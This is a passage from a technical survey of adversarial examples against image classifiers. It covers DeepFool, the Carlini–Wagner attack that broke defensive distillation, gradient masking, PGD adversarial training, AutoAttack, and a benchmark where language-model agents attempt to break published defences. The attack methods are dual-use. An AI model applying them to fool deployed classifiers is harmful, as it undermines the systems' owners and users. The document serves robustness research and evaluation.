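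The difference fits the hypothesis, but 54.3% agreement is high for a model chosen for its nonlinearity. The researchers attribute this to a strong linear component in the RBF network's behaviour. Some agreement would arise anyway, since a damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0. They claim only that linearity accounts for a significant share of the transferred mistakes.

### DeepFool and the limits of a single step

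If a network were truly linear, one step would be enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, kept the linear approximation but recomputed it after every step. Consider a classifier with two classes that chooses between them by the sign of f(x). If f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest route to the boundary, measured in the ℓ2 norm, runs straight along w:

r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

Substituting this gives f(x + r) = f(x) − f(x) = 0. For a network, DeepFool uses the gradient at the current image instead of w:

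r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

The attack takes this step, recomputes f and its gradient at the new image, and repeats until the sign of f changes. The attacker doesn't need to choose a perturbation size, because f and its gradient determine the length of each step.

Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 1, with f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, and the image is at (2, 0). The true distance to the boundary is 1. At the start, f is 3 and the gradient is (4, 0), so the first step covers 0.75. The next two cover 0.225 and 0.025. The steps approach the circle without crossing it, which is why DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 at the end.

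With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class from the gap between the two classes' scores and the difference between those scores' gradients, then steps towards the nearest class. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual for a collection of attack software, notes that DeepFool can't aim at a chosen class. DeepFool also doesn't guarantee the shortest perturbation.

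On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations were slightly shorter than those of the 2013 attack, and each took about a second to compute instead of more than 50.

The comparison with FGSM is somewhat unfair. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM a single ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so easy images received a larger change than they needed. FGSM also optimizes its step for the ℓ∞ norm, not ℓ2. When the researchers measured both attacks in the ℓ∞ norm on four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were only about two to three times as large.

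On some datasets, FGSM failed on part of the images even when ε was very large, which is stronger evidence against a fully linear account. In a linear classifier without pixel clipping, the FGSM step raises at least one wrong class's score relative to the right one in proportion to ε, so a large enough step always succeeds. In a neural network, the gradient at the original image can point the wrong way farther out. An attack that recomputes the gradient can correct its direction, and so finds examples that a single step misses. The same experiments also support a weaker version of the linear account. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps, so the linear approximation seems to be good over very short distances.

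Measuring robustness with a one-step attack can also be misleading. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images alone and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM overestimated the improvement and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin accept that small changes add up, but they object that the score may also grow with the number of pixels, so a large n alone doesn't determine whether the changes outweigh the score. In the earlier example, suppose the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, the score typically varies by only about 2, and a shift of 10.5 overwhelms it. If the weights all have the same sign, the score is about 750, and the same shift is trivial.

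To test this, they enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both had a 2.7% error rate. Fooling each one on 99% of digits required a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, even though the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

Enlarging a small digit adds pixels but little new detail, so the result doesn't show what happens with real photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this problem by shrinking detailed photographs, and found that their attacks on 192 networks generally got easier as resolution rose.

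Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and adds up the pixel values in the right half. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, and by then a person can't tell which class the image belongs to either. So linearity in many dimensions is not enough to produce adversarial examples, contrary to the claim in the 2014 paper.

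Their alternative is that the boundary lies close to the data because it is tilted. Suppose each image has only two numbers. One class lies near (1, 0), the other near (−1, 0), and the second number always stays within 0.01 of zero. The rule "x₁ is positive" separates the classes, and an image at (1, 0) has to move a distance of 1 to cross the boundary. The rule "x₁ + 10x₂ is positive" separates them equally well, but the image now has to move only 1/√101, or about 0.1, almost entirely in x₂. Tests on ordinary images can't reveal the difference, because those images hardly vary in x₂.

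Photographs have many directions of low variance, and a classifier may tilt along them when it fits quirks of its training data. Tanay and Griffin trained a classifier to tell 3s from 7s. With a strong penalty on large weights, its weight vector was almost parallel to the line joining the average 3 and the average 7, and the perturbations needed to fool it were large and resembled the difference between those two averages. When they weakened the penalty, the weight vector became almost perpendicular to that line, and the perturbations shrank and looked like faint noise, much like those that fool GoogLeNet.

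Test error rose at the weakest penalties, so the authors suggested that adversarial examples in deep networks are also a symptom of overfitting. One of their own results makes this doubtful, because it evidently shows that a strongly tilted boundary can generalise well. When they rescaled each pixel by how much it varied and tuned the classifier for the best test performance, its error fell to 1.2%, yet its boundary was more tilted than any they had obtained without rescaling.

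The tilting objection is also consistent with much of the linear explanation. The tilted boundaries in these experiments are flat, and one step along the weights crosses them. The objection offers a reason why some linear boundaries lie much closer to the data than others. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks with the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt.

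### The linear account in recent work

Researchers still cite the linear explanation, usually as one proposal among several. The background section of *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) presents it as a proposed primary factor. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call it foundational but say it does not easily explain why iterative attacks beat single-step ones, which suggests that local nonlinearity matters. They find no consensus on what causes adversarial examples.

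Their own explanation concerns the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that this set spans about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. A set that spans so many dimensions lies close to almost any image. Another recent proposal, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

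*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reverses the 2014 argument by using FGSM to measure linearity. It studies ways of altering images so that networks can't learn much from them, and takes a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign of a more linear network. The inference is shaky, because accuracy under FGSM also drops when a decision boundary lies close to the data, which can happen without the network being any more linear.

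## The Carlini–Wagner attack and the failure of defensive distillation

The attacks described so far all follow a network's input gradient, so shrinking that gradient looks like an obvious defence. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed a training method that did this, defensive distillation, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. In their tests, it cut one attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%. Within a year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, had found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks.

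### Training with a softer softmax

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network labels the training images with probabilities, and a smaller one learns from those labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", which carries more information than the label "7" alone. Papernot and colleagues kept this procedure but gave both networks the same design, because they wanted robustness rather than a smaller network.

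Both networks train with a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

A high temperature flattens the probabilities. At T = 100, the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "bus" give about 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After training, the second network classifies new images with T set back to 1.

The researchers tested the defence with a targeted attack that makes large changes to a few pixel values. For each of 100 images, they tried to induce each of the nine wrong classes by changing at most 112 values. At T = 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unperturbed images never dropped by more than 1.37 percentage points. The following July, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive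 Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM.

### Why the gradients vanished

To justify the defence, Papernot and colleagues argued that if the logits stay fixed, a higher T makes the probabilities less sensitive to every pixel. They expected the trained weights to keep this low sensitivity when T returned to 1, but wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

But training still rewards confident answers, so when the softmax divides the logits by 100, the network learns logits about 100 times larger. To get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 100, it needs logits of 200, 100 and 0. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the ten logits for each MNIST image and found an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

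When T is set back to 1, these huge logits saturate the softmax, so one probability is almost exactly 1 and the others almost exactly 0. Small changes to the pixels then hardly affect the probabilities. Papernot and colleagues had presented this effect as evidence that the defence worked. In the distilled CIFAR-10 network, the average gradient entry was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images, compared with 8 in the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, which can't represent positive numbers much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so an attacker reading these gradients sees mostly zeros.

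None of this moves the boundaries between classes, because multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) took the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used, divided the logits by T before the softmax to undo the scaling, and made two smaller changes. The modified attack reached the chosen class in 96.4% of attempts on a distilled MNIST network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, but they warn that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

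Scaling doesn't explain everything. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the same division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why.

### The attack step by step

A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the two researchers introduced an attack of their own. Like the 2013 attack, it adds a distance and a loss together and minimises the sum:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

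Here c multiplies the loss instead of the distance, so a small c now favours leaving the image alone.

The main change is the loss f. Writing Z(x′)ᵢ for the logit of class i and t for the target class, it is

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

This is a margin loss, which measures how far the target's logit falls below the largest other logit. With κ = 0, the loss reaches zero as soon as the two are equal. After that, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, the search only has to shrink the perturbation. The usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the target's probability, never quite reaches zero, so minimizing it keeps increasing the model's confidence in the target. An attacker who wants a confident wrong answer can set κ above zero, and the target's logit must then exceed every other logit by at least κ.

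Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on MNIST. With randomly chosen targets, the logit margin succeeded every time, while the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded on only 44% of attempts. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but with a mean distortion of 4.35 instead of 3.47. (The paper nevertheless calls cross-entropy the worst of the seven.)

Carlini and Wagner explain the difference by noting that a probability is hard to balance against a distance. They report that the probability's slope is about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, so the search neglects the distance. The target's logit changed almost linearly along the same path, so a single c could work throughout.

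The next step keeps the pixels in range. The attack searches over a new variable w, which can take any value, and sets

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives mid-grey, and a w of 2 gives 0.98. Clipping the values inside the loss function instead can trap the search, because a pixel past the limit stops affecting the loss and its gradient becomes zero. In the experiments, the method of limiting pixel values mattered much less than the choice of loss function. Clipping the image after each step gave a mean distortion of 3.41, slightly lower than the 3.47 with tanh.

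Finally, a binary search looks for the smallest c that produces the target class, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but made the perturbations larger than necessary. The search also cancels the effect of distillation on the logits. If every logit is 100 times larger, the margin is too, and dividing c by 100 gives the same minimisation problem.

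Carlini and Wagner also built versions of the attack for two other norms. The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so following it does not reduce others that are nearly as large. Their ℓ∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold and gradually lowers the threshold. For the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, they ran the ℓ2 attack repeatedly and each time restored the pixel that contributed least.

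### A three-class example

Suppose a picture of a cat has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "bus", and the attacker wants "bus". Moving the image a distance of 1 in some direction lowers the cat and dog logits by 0.5 each and raises the bus logit by 0.3. In an idealised distilled network, every logit and every change is 100 times larger.

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
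| Logits for cat, dog, bus | 2, 1, 0 | 200, 100, 0 |
| Probability of "bus" | 0.09 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 |
| Change in that probability per unit of distance | +0.066 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Margin by which "bus" trails | 2 | 200 |
| Change in the margin per unit of distance | −0.8 | −80 |

An attack that follows the probability of "bus" gets no usable direction from the distilled network. But the margin still falls steeply there, and it reaches zero at the same distance in both networks (2/0.8 = 200/80 = 2.5), so distillation has not moved the boundary any farther away.

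Part of the problem is rounding. A program that calculates minus the logarithm of the bus probability directly from the logits gets 200, with a slope of −80. If it calculates the probability first, the result rounds to 0, which has no logarithm. Careful arithmetic doesn't help an untargeted attack, because the network gives "cat" a probability of almost exactly 1, so the loss on that class is almost flat.

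### Distances with and without distillation

Carlini and Wagner's attack reached the chosen class on every attempt against both ordinary and distilled networks. They counted a success however large the perturbation was, so this 100% can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.45%, which had a limit of 112 changed values. The distances are more informative. These are the averages for randomly chosen target classes, with distillation at T = 100:

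| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

On MNIST, the 19 pixels changed are far below the old limit of 112. The paper concludes that distillation "added almost no value", which is slightly overstated for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances rose by around 80%. Even so, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.023 is about 6/255, within the common budget of 8/255.

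If distillation worked as claimed, raising the temperature should have pushed adversarial examples further from the original images. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no relation between temperature and average distance (a correlation of −0.05). Higher temperatures made the older attack fail more often without making the network more robust.

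Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They computed perturbations on an ordinary MNIST network and raised κ so that it gave wrong answers with high confidence. At κ = 40, nearly all of these perturbations transferred to the distilled network. Transfer to another ordinary network was equally successful at about κ = 20, so distillation made transfer harder but didn't stop it. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a revised version.

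The attack also gave a better measure of the robustness of undefended networks because it found smaller perturbations. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, its untargeted ℓ2 perturbations averaged 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. The paper claims that its ℓ∞ attack could make the classifier assign any class to an ImageNet picture by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. The average changes it reports are larger, about 1.5 intensity levels for a random target and 2.5 for the least likely class.

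### Gradient masking in other defences

Gradient masking is the general name for what happened here: a defence leaves the attacker without useful gradients, while the adversarial examples remain. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, checked how common it was. They took the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set. (One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its authors had not intended as a defence.)

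The defences masked their gradients in three ways. Some added a step with no usable derivative, such as JPEG compression. Athalye and colleagues ran the real step when computing the network's answer, but substituted a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Other defences altered the image at random, which made the gradient from a single draw misleading. The attack therefore averaged gradients over many draws. A third group passed the image through such a long calculation that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

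| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the original tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

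Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The encoding had made the network weaker, apparently because the network had trained against an attack that couldn't find the worst perturbations. The two defences that didn't mask their gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their robustness below what had been claimed.

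Gradient masking often leaves signs in a defence's own test results. One sign is that a white-box attack does worse than a transferred one, as happened with the adversarially trained network from 2014. Similarly, the thermometer model kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images computed on another network. Other signs are that one gradient step beats many, or that random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, any attack should succeed every time, because it can replace the whole picture, so a lower success rate means the attack is faulty.

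### Attacks designed for the defence

After breaking defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone who sees an attack fail should find out why, and whether a small change would make it work. Athalye and colleagues turned this into a rule that every proposed defence must include an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack.

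They also recommend combining attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a network on half the test images and a second fools it on the other half. Reported separately, each attack leaves the network with 50% accuracy. But an attacker can use whichever works on a given image, so the robust accuracy is 0%.

Testing a defence with adaptive attacks isn't enough if the attacks are weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. If they are right, a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack can reveal that a defence is weak, but a defence that withstands the set may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

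### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language-model agents can break defences automatically. By their count, later researchers had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent counts as breaking a defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half of that on unperturbed images.

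The best agent on the research code, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 research defences and 13 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 exercises but only 6 or 9 of the research defences (the paper gives both numbers). For most defences, the agents never got as far as designing an attack. The best one got only 31 of the 51 working in the required form and obtained gradients from 22. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. The scores therefore reflect difficulty running old research code as much as the strength of the defences, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The researchers also caution that a success in the benchmark isn't a definitive break, because they may have run a defence in a simplified form or with poor settings.

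Adaptive attacks can also be flawed. The 2025 note on multi-resolution self-ensembles, a recent defence for image classifiers, reported implementation errors in the attacks other researchers had used against this defence. A low robust accuracy therefore needs checking too, starting with whether the adversarial images stay within the perturbation budget.

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICML conference in 2026, argues that robustness to small perturbations is still largely unsolved and that researchers have moved on to problems that are even harder to evaluate. With an image classifier, a wrong label is easy to recognise, and an attacker can use the gradient to produce one. With a language model, researchers must decide whether a free-form answer is harmful, often by asking another language model, which may itself be open to attack. Text also can't change by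 tiny amounts as pixels can, so gradient methods work poorly, and people still find stronger attacks by hand than programs do. Companies update closed models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

Rando and colleagues discuss the reply that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that real attacks are worth demonstrating even when "harm" is hard to define. But they think researchers who can't make progress on a precisely stated problem are unlikely to make progress on a vague one.

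Image attacks on VLMs fall in between: the pixels still give the attacker a usable gradient, but the output is free text.

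## Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Adversarial training was the only kind of defence whose claims held up in the tests by Athalye and colleagues. It took its modern form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on FGSM images, but FGSM takes only one gradient step, so it is a weak attack to train against. Mądry and colleagues first defined what a robust network should achieve, then looked for a procedure that comes close to it.

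### The min-max problem

Let θ be the network's weights and L its loss on an image x with label y. The researchers posed this problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

E is the average over images. The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that attack. If the average is close to zero, almost no image has a harmful perturbation within the budget, so even attacks invented later would rarely succeed within it.

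Nobody can solve either half exactly for a large network. For the inner half, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

where α is the step size and ∇L is the input gradient. The projection Π returns the nearest image within the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, it cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. (Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss. It descends on the negative loss.) FGSM is the special case of one step of length ε from the original image.

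Here is an example with two pixel values, a budget of 8 intensity levels and a step of 6. Suppose the changes δ₁ and δ₂ raise the loss by

(10δ₁ + 4δ₂ − δ₂²) / 100

The gradient is (0.10, 0.04 − 0.02δ₂), so a larger δ₁ always helps the attacker, while δ₂ helps only up to 2.

| | Changes before projection | Changes after projection | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | – | (4, −2) | 0.28 |
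| First step | (10, 4) | (8, 4) | 0.80 |
| Second step | (14, −2) | (8, −2) | 0.68 |

Both gradient entries are positive at first, so the first step adds 6 to each change, giving (10, 4), and the projection cuts the 10 back to 8. At (8, 4), the second gradient entry is negative, so the second step subtracts 6 from δ₂. This overshoots the best value, and the loss falls. With this step size, δ₂ will keep alternating between 4 and −2. Both points still give a higher loss than the FGSM result, (8, 8), which raises the loss by only 0.48. The largest possible increase is 0.84, at (8, 2).

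### A hundred thousand restarts

A real network's loss has many peaks, and PGD may stop at a low one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses were tightly clustered with no extreme outliers, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The peaks were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and lay in directions nearly at right angles to each other. So an image has many different perturbations that are about equally harmful.

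The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss will find a much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network trained to resist PGD will resist all such first-order attacks, which included nearly every attack in use at the time.

The experiment can't rule out a rare, much higher peak, as the paper concedes. If only one starting point in a million led to such a peak, 100,000 restarts would miss it about 90% of the time. Restarts also matter more than the clustering suggests. On the MNIST network described below, using 20 runs of 100 steps instead of one cut accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%.

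### Danskin's theorem

Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of images and then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed versions. It isn't obvious that this lowers the inner maximum, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, says when the change can be ignored. Write φ(θ) for the maximum loss on one image. If the loss is smooth in θ and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

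∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y)

with both gradients taken with respect to the weights. So one may find δ*, hold it fixed and train on it.

Neither condition strictly holds, because networks contain units with kinks, such as max(0, z), and PGD finds only local maxima. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, though adversarial training works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case where a perturbation short of the maximum yields a zero gradient, so training stalls.

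Ties cause another problem. Suppose perturbations A and B give losses of 2 + θ and 2 − θ, and θ is 0. A training step on A that lowers θ to −0.1 cuts A's loss to 1.9 but raises B's to 2.1, so the worst case gets worse. Mądry and colleagues claim in their appendix that training on any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof shows only the weaker statement that the loss rises when the weights move the opposite way. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 algorithm that addresses the problem of ties by combining the gradients from several adversarial examples.

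The better argument for the method is empirical. Throughout training, the loss on freshly perturbed images fell steadily.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, with a budget of 8/255. They compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times wider:

| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20 PGD steps |
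|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | ordinary images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard width | FGSM images | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard width | PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM images classify those images better than unaltered ones, yet PGD fools them every time. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can overfit to them.

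On MNIST, the budget was 0.3, or about 77 intensity levels. The network got 98.8% of unaltered digits right and 89.3% under the strongest attack. This robustness came partly from the first layer, where only 3 of the 32 filters were active. Each had become a simple threshold, which removes small changes to dark pixels. When the researchers built such features in by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. The adversarially trained network's robustness fell sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3.

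Robustness needed larger networks. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of permitted perturbations around each image, not just the images, and this can require a much more complicated boundary. The smallest MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, could learn the digits from ordinary images but gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10, widening the network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under PGD by only 2.1.

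### APGD and AutoAttack

PGD's result depends on the step size, which researchers used to choose by hand. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts it automatically. The first step is 2ε long, so the search can cross the whole budget. At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it returns to the best point so far. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search starts broad and becomes increasingly local. Each step also keeps a quarter of the previous movement as momentum.

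In the two-pixel example, if we return to (8, 4) and halve the step to 3, δ₂ becomes 1 and the rise in loss reaches 0.83, almost the maximum.

Croce and Hein also replaced the loss. Cross-entropy loses its gradient when logits are very large, as in defensive distillation. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

where z_y is the right class's logit. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the loss is −1/2. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −100/200, the same value, so a network can't hide behind the scale of its outputs.

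AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss
- APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published models. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. AutoAttack needed several different attacks because some models resisted one attack but did much worse against another. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy and 0% against the DLR version. Another had 79.28% against FAB and 20.44% against Square Attack.

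These results limit the conjecture about first-order attacks. Both versions of APGD use only gradients, so the 89-point gap between them shows that one gradient attack can do far better than another on some networks. The results fit the conjecture much better on the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, where the two versions left 44.75% and 44.28% accuracy and all four attacks together left 44.04%. On their MNIST model, Square Attack beat both versions of APGD, leaving 88.56% accuracy compared with 90.57%. The thresholds in that network's first layer may partly explain this, since no gradient passes through a threshold to a pixel well below it.

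AutoAttack remains the usual test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark, but Croce and Hein, who introduced it, proposed it only as a minimum test.

### The current leaders

RobustBench ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench*, it generally excludes models with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop inside, because these often only mask gradients. The project's tables of downloadable models had these leaders in May 2026:

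| Images | Budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR budget, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Ordinary models on the same lists score 0.00% under attack.

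No entry in the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet ℓ∞ tables is newer than 2024. The figures reported for first place on CIFAR-10 also differ. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a model called MeanSparse at 75.28% robust accuracy, while RobustBench's table lists it at 73.10%. RobustBench records the lowest figure from any known attack, so the difference might come from a later attack.

### What more compute would buy

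The CIFAR-10 leader comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas for the loss, including this one for perfect synthetic data:

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E doesn't. Poorer synthetic images raise E and make additional data less useful.

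The formulas suggested that earlier record holders were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images, reached 71.59% robust accuracy with the same training compute as the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%. A larger training run then set the record of 73.71%.

Further progress seems to require far more computation. The fitted curve for robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best model. This estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is unreliable, and it assumes today's training methods and architectures.

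To compare people with their best network, three of the researchers then classified the 2,629 perturbed test images that had fooled it. They averaged 90.46% on the full test set, assuming they would have got all the other images right. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the participants chose the same wrong class as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

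The human score is strikingly close to the predicted plateau, but it comes from three people who knew the project. The perturbations were also computed to fool a network rather than people, so the study doesn't show how accurate people would be under a direct attack. The study does show that 100% is an unreasonable target for this benchmark.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in training data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. The attacks were random noise, masks, corruptions and changes of style, and none used gradient search, so the results are not evidence for or against the plateau.

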